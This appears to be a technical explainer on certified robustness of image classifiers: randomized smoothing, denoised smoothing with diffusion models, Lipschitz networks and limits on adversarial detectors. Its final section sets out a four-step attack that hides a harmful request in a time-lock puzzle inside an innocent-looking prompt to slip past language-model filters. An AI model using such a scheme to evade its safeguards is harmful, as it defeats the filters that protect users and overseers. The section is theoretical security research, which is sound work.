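Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and A gets a share $p$ of the votes at $x$. A perturbation $\rho$ shifts every noisy copy of $x$ by the same amount. How many votes A loses depends on where the classifier's errors lie, and the proof derives the worst possible arrangement.

The shift does most damage if all the errors lie where it increases the density of noisy copies most. For Gaussian noise, this increase depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\rho$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\rho$ and labels everything beyond it B. For A to win a share $p$ at $x$, the boundary has to lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After the shift, A's share is

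$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\rho\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which is above one half as long as $\|\rho\|_2$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers A's share to 91% at worst, and one of length 1.0 lowers it to 63%. At length 1.2 the share could be 47%, and B could win.

This argument holds however the attacker found $\rho$, whether through gradients, queries or stolen weights. The operator only has to keep the noise unpredictable, which is possible by drawing new noise for every image. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could look for a perturbation that fools those particular copies.

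The earlier two-pixel classifier shows how this differs from testing with an attack. With the rectifier that sets $a$ to 0, the wrapped score is $4b$, and the clean image has $b = 1$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves $b$ positive with probability $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, so the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$. This equals the length of the shortest perturbation that fools the system, whereas the estimate from the unaware attack was 1.25.

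Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so they may resist perturbations beyond the certified radius. But Cohen and his co-authors also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the worst-case classifier would produce the same shares.

### The number of votes

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the operator estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label. They then count how many of 100,000 new copies get that label and calculate a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, so about one in 1,000 such certificates may be wrong on average.

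Even if every copy gets the same label, a finite sample cannot show that $p$ is 1. With $n$ unanimous votes at this confidence level, the bound on $p$ is $0.001^{1/n}$, which limits the radius as follows.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5012 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
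| 100,000 | 0.9999 | 1.91 |

Cohen's team took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 such pictures takes more than 1,500 hours of processor time.

The operator can save most of this time by predicting the label without calculating a radius. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%. Skipping the radius doesn't change the smoothed classifier's robustness, but a small sample may fail to identify its label. When the vote is too close, the system abstains. This happened on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The system then abstains, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt a service.

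### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so $p$ is low and the certified radius is small or zero. Cohen's team solved this by training the classifier on noisy images, but a wrapper is meant to avoid retraining the classifier. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier and smoothed the two together.

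This denoiser has an easier task than the rectifiers described so far. It only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the operator added, whose distribution the operator knows exactly. It does not have to remove the attacker's perturbation, which may follow a pattern nobody has seen before, because the theorem already accounts for it.

Salman's team trained denoisers to restore the clean image, to preserve the classifier's label, or to do the first and then the second. Training for the label requires gradients through the classifier. Customers of commercial image services don't have these, so the team trained the denoiser with surrogate classifiers instead. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 31% with surrogates and 33% with access to the classifier's weights. The team also certified predictions from services run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

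In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model and used BEiT, a much stronger public classifier, without training either further. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius.

| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
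|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no denoiser | 4 (12) | 0 (0) | – | – |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, custom denoiser | 33 (60) | 14 (38) | – | – |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (57) | 12 (44) |
| BEiT, diffusion denoiser | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |

At the smaller radii, a wrapper made from existing parts did better than any earlier system trained for the purpose. At radius 3.0, the best specially trained system was still ahead, with 23.4%. Carlini's group suspect that a diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong, so the classifier sees an object from the wrong class.

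Part of the gain came from the better classifier. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.0% with a classifier also trained on a larger image collection, and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model helped too, because its training covers a wide range of noise levels. An unchanged classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at $\sigma = 0.5$, compared with 72.3% after normal diffusion training.

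A strong public classifier can still have lower certified accuracy than one trained specifically for smoothing. On handwritten digits with $\sigma = 0.25$, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 90.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 for an existing diffusion model and classifier. SmoothMix, which trains the classifier for smoothing, reached 96.9%.

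### What the certificate leaves uncovered

The certified radii are small compared with the perturbations in most of the attacks described earlier. If an attacker changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2,$$

more than ten times the radius of 1.16 from the first example. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 1.16 changes each value by about three-quarters of one brightness level, less than the smallest step that an eight-bit image can store. At 8 levels per value, it can change only about 1,370 of the 150,528 values.

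The certificate is also too small to cover the universal perturbations that Akhtar and colleagues built their rectifying network to stop. On the scale from 0 to 1, their Euclidean limit of 2,000 is about 7.8, and their maximum-norm perturbations had average lengths between 9.4 and 11.2. Smoothing may still defeat some of these perturbations in practice.

More noise would increase the radius, but a radius of 12.2 at $p = 0.99$ would require $\sigma \approx 5.2$, about five times the brightness range. Accuracy drops seriously long before that. BEiT alone labeled 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy with the diffusion denoiser in front was 82.8% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0.

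The gap is narrower for smaller images, but it remains. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of only 1.74. Even at the smaller radius of 1.0, the diffusion version had a certified accuracy of 32.1%, or 35.5% after further training of the classifier.

The Euclidean guarantee is more useful against changes concentrated in a few places. A perturbation of length 1.0 could move one brightness value across the whole range, or 100 values by about 25 levels each. The theorem covers a rotated picture or a large sticker on a road sign only if the change is small enough in Euclidean length.

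### Purification without the count

Diffusion purification uses nearly the same parts as denoised smoothing. DiffPure's noisy image is

$$\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z = \sqrt{a_t}\,(x + \sigma z) \quad\text{with}\quad \sigma^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t},$$

which is a rescaled noisy copy of the kind that smoothing uses. One run of DiffPure therefore amounts to a single vote. Because the theorem allows $f$ to be random, an operator who ran the purifier thousands of times and counted the labels could calculate a certificate.

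DiffPure normally runs once and gives no estimate of $p$, so claims about its robustness rely on tests against attacks. Kassis and colleagues tested a majority vote over ten purifications, but even ten unanimous labels certify a radius of only 0.0015 at $\sigma = 0.5$, as the table of votes shows.

Carlini and colleagues also remove all the noise in one step, whereas DiffPure uses many. This makes thousands of votes practical, and they found that classifiers recognise the resulting images better. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The usual multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step, which destroys information about the original, and fills the gaps with sharp details that may belong to a different object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise reports that extra random steps lowered accuracy on clean images.

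The fresh noise seems to matter more than the number of steps. When Carlini's group tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise, going from one step to 18 raised accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images, with $\sigma = 1.0$, from 35.8% to 53.8% for one classifier and from 50.8% to 54.0% for another.

### Larger radii at lower cost

A single noise level suits some images and harms others, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses $\sigma$ for each image. SSNI does something similar for purification, but a certificate requires more care because a perturbation might change the chosen noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* proves that the guarantee holds if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified radius.

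One two-stage method treats the choice of the noise level $\sigma$ as a classification task and smooths it as well. The first stage returns a noise level and a radius within which no perturbation can change it. The second stage uses that noise level to label the image and returns a radius for the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the failure probabilities of the two certificates add up. On ImageNet, the method's reported certified accuracy is 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% higher than that of earlier methods at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. It takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. If these are relative gains, like those reported for CIFAR-10, the largest would add between eight and nine percentage points to a certified accuracy of 50%.

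Other recent work reduces the number of samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network. The paper reports nearly ten times faster certification and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. The approximation requires the network's derivatives, so this method would not suit a customer who sees only a service's labels. *RRISE* investigates whether a learned estimator can replace most of the repeated runs for a new image.

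Another approach needs no noise. If a two-class score $s(x)$ differs between any two images by at most $K$ times the distance between them, no perturbation shorter than $|s(x)|/K$ can change its sign. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks of one to two billion weights that keep $K$ at 1. At a radius of 1, they improve certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. Their certificates hold with certainty, rather than with the 99.9% confidence of noise-based certificates, and each requires far less computation.

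However, this guarantee applies to a specially built classifier. When a rectifier is placed in front of an ordinary classifier, the combined bound is the product of their values of $K$. The classifier's $K$ is usually so large that the certified radius would be close to zero unless the rectifier removed nearly all the differences between images.

### From robust detection to robust classification

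Rejecting a suspicious image seems easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a system labels an image correctly when it is clean, and either rejects it or labels it correctly after any perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$. Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and resists every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon/2$:

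1. Run the original system on the incoming image and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the label of that image, or a random label if there is none.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. The attacker has moved the image by at most $\epsilon/2$ and the search moves it by at most $\epsilon/2$ more, so the accepted image lies within $\epsilon$ of the clean one. The original system correctly labels every image it accepts in that range. The search always finds an accepted image, because the clean image itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked one.

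For example, suppose the clean image of one class is at 0 on a number line, that of another class is at 10, and the system accepts only inputs within 1 of either. The system resists perturbations of size 8, since it rejects an image moved from 0 to 8. If the attacker moves the image from 0 to 4, the search covers everything from 0 to 8. It finds accepted images near 0 but none near 10, so it returns the right label.

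Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier resisting perturbations of size $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector that works up to $\epsilon$. If computing time is ignored, letting a defence reject inputs therefore at most doubles the perturbation size it can withstand. Certified systems on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

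The search in step 2 is far too slow for a real neural network, so the theorem does not give a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. He argues that a lack of data, not of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, so even a slow classifier would be surprising if it were far better than the best known one. The claims made for 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a classifier. For example, one detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that budget. Attackers later broke many of the 14 detectors, some of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

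Passing this test proves little about whether a detector works. The Odds are Odd, the noise-based detector described in the previous section, was one of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible under the test, but Tramèr's team had already defeated it completely.

The same calculation casts doubt on the detector that Akhtar and colleagues proposed as a fallback. For GoogLeNet and a maximum-norm budget of 10/255, it correctly classified 98.5% of images as clean or perturbed. Its rates of false alarms and missed perturbations therefore add up to about 3%, and GoogLeNet mislabels another 30.7% of clean images. If the detector worked equally well against every perturbation of that size, a system that rejected flagged images would have a robust accuracy of at least 66%. That would imply a classifier with 66% robust accuracy at 5/255, but the best one in Tramèr's comparison had 30%. The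 detection rate measured on the five test perturbations therefore almost certainly would not hold against those that an adaptive attacker would compute.

The theorem does not rule out a detector that catches a fixed list of attacks, or one that stops attackers with little computing power. It applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for adversarial stickers does not. Because the search is so slow, a proof that robust classifiers are hard to compute would not show that robust detectors are also hard to compute.

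### Filters for language models

Another kind of limit comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that inspect a prompt before it reaches a language model, and proves that some models cannot be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model.

Their attack hides a request in a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. The solution is the remainder of $r^{2^t}$ after division by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows only $n$ has to start from $r$ and square repeatedly, $t$ times, but someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent first. For example, with $n = 3 \times 11 = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ can be replaced by its remainder after division by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, which is 4, so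 the solution is $2^4 = 16$ and the ten squarings are unnecessary.

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution, which produces a string that looks random.
2. A small language model writes an innocent prompt, but takes its random choices of words from this string.
3. The target model works out which random choices would have led to those words, and so recovers the string.
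4. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide the string. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to much slower filters and needs only a weaker cryptographic assumption.

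Of the paper's results, the one on filters that rewrite prompts is the most similar to the case of a rectifier. It applies if the filter makes only edits that a watermark hidden in the text could survive, because a hidden request can then survive them too. A filter that rewrote the prompt more thoroughly would fall outside the theorem, but might also lose what the user meant.

All these theorems show that such models could exist, but they don't show that any current model behaves this way. The target model has to decode hidden requests, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they note that cryptographic weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than \$60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

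The results do not carry over directly to image wrappers. An image classifier does not solve puzzles hidden in its input, and a diffusion purifier usually takes longer to run than the classifier it protects, which violates the main assumption. Ball et al. conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, but their main theorem rules out only a fast filter that works for every model. Smoothing works for every classifier without access to its internals, because it does not depend on detecting malicious inputs and only limits how much a small change to the input can affect the vote.
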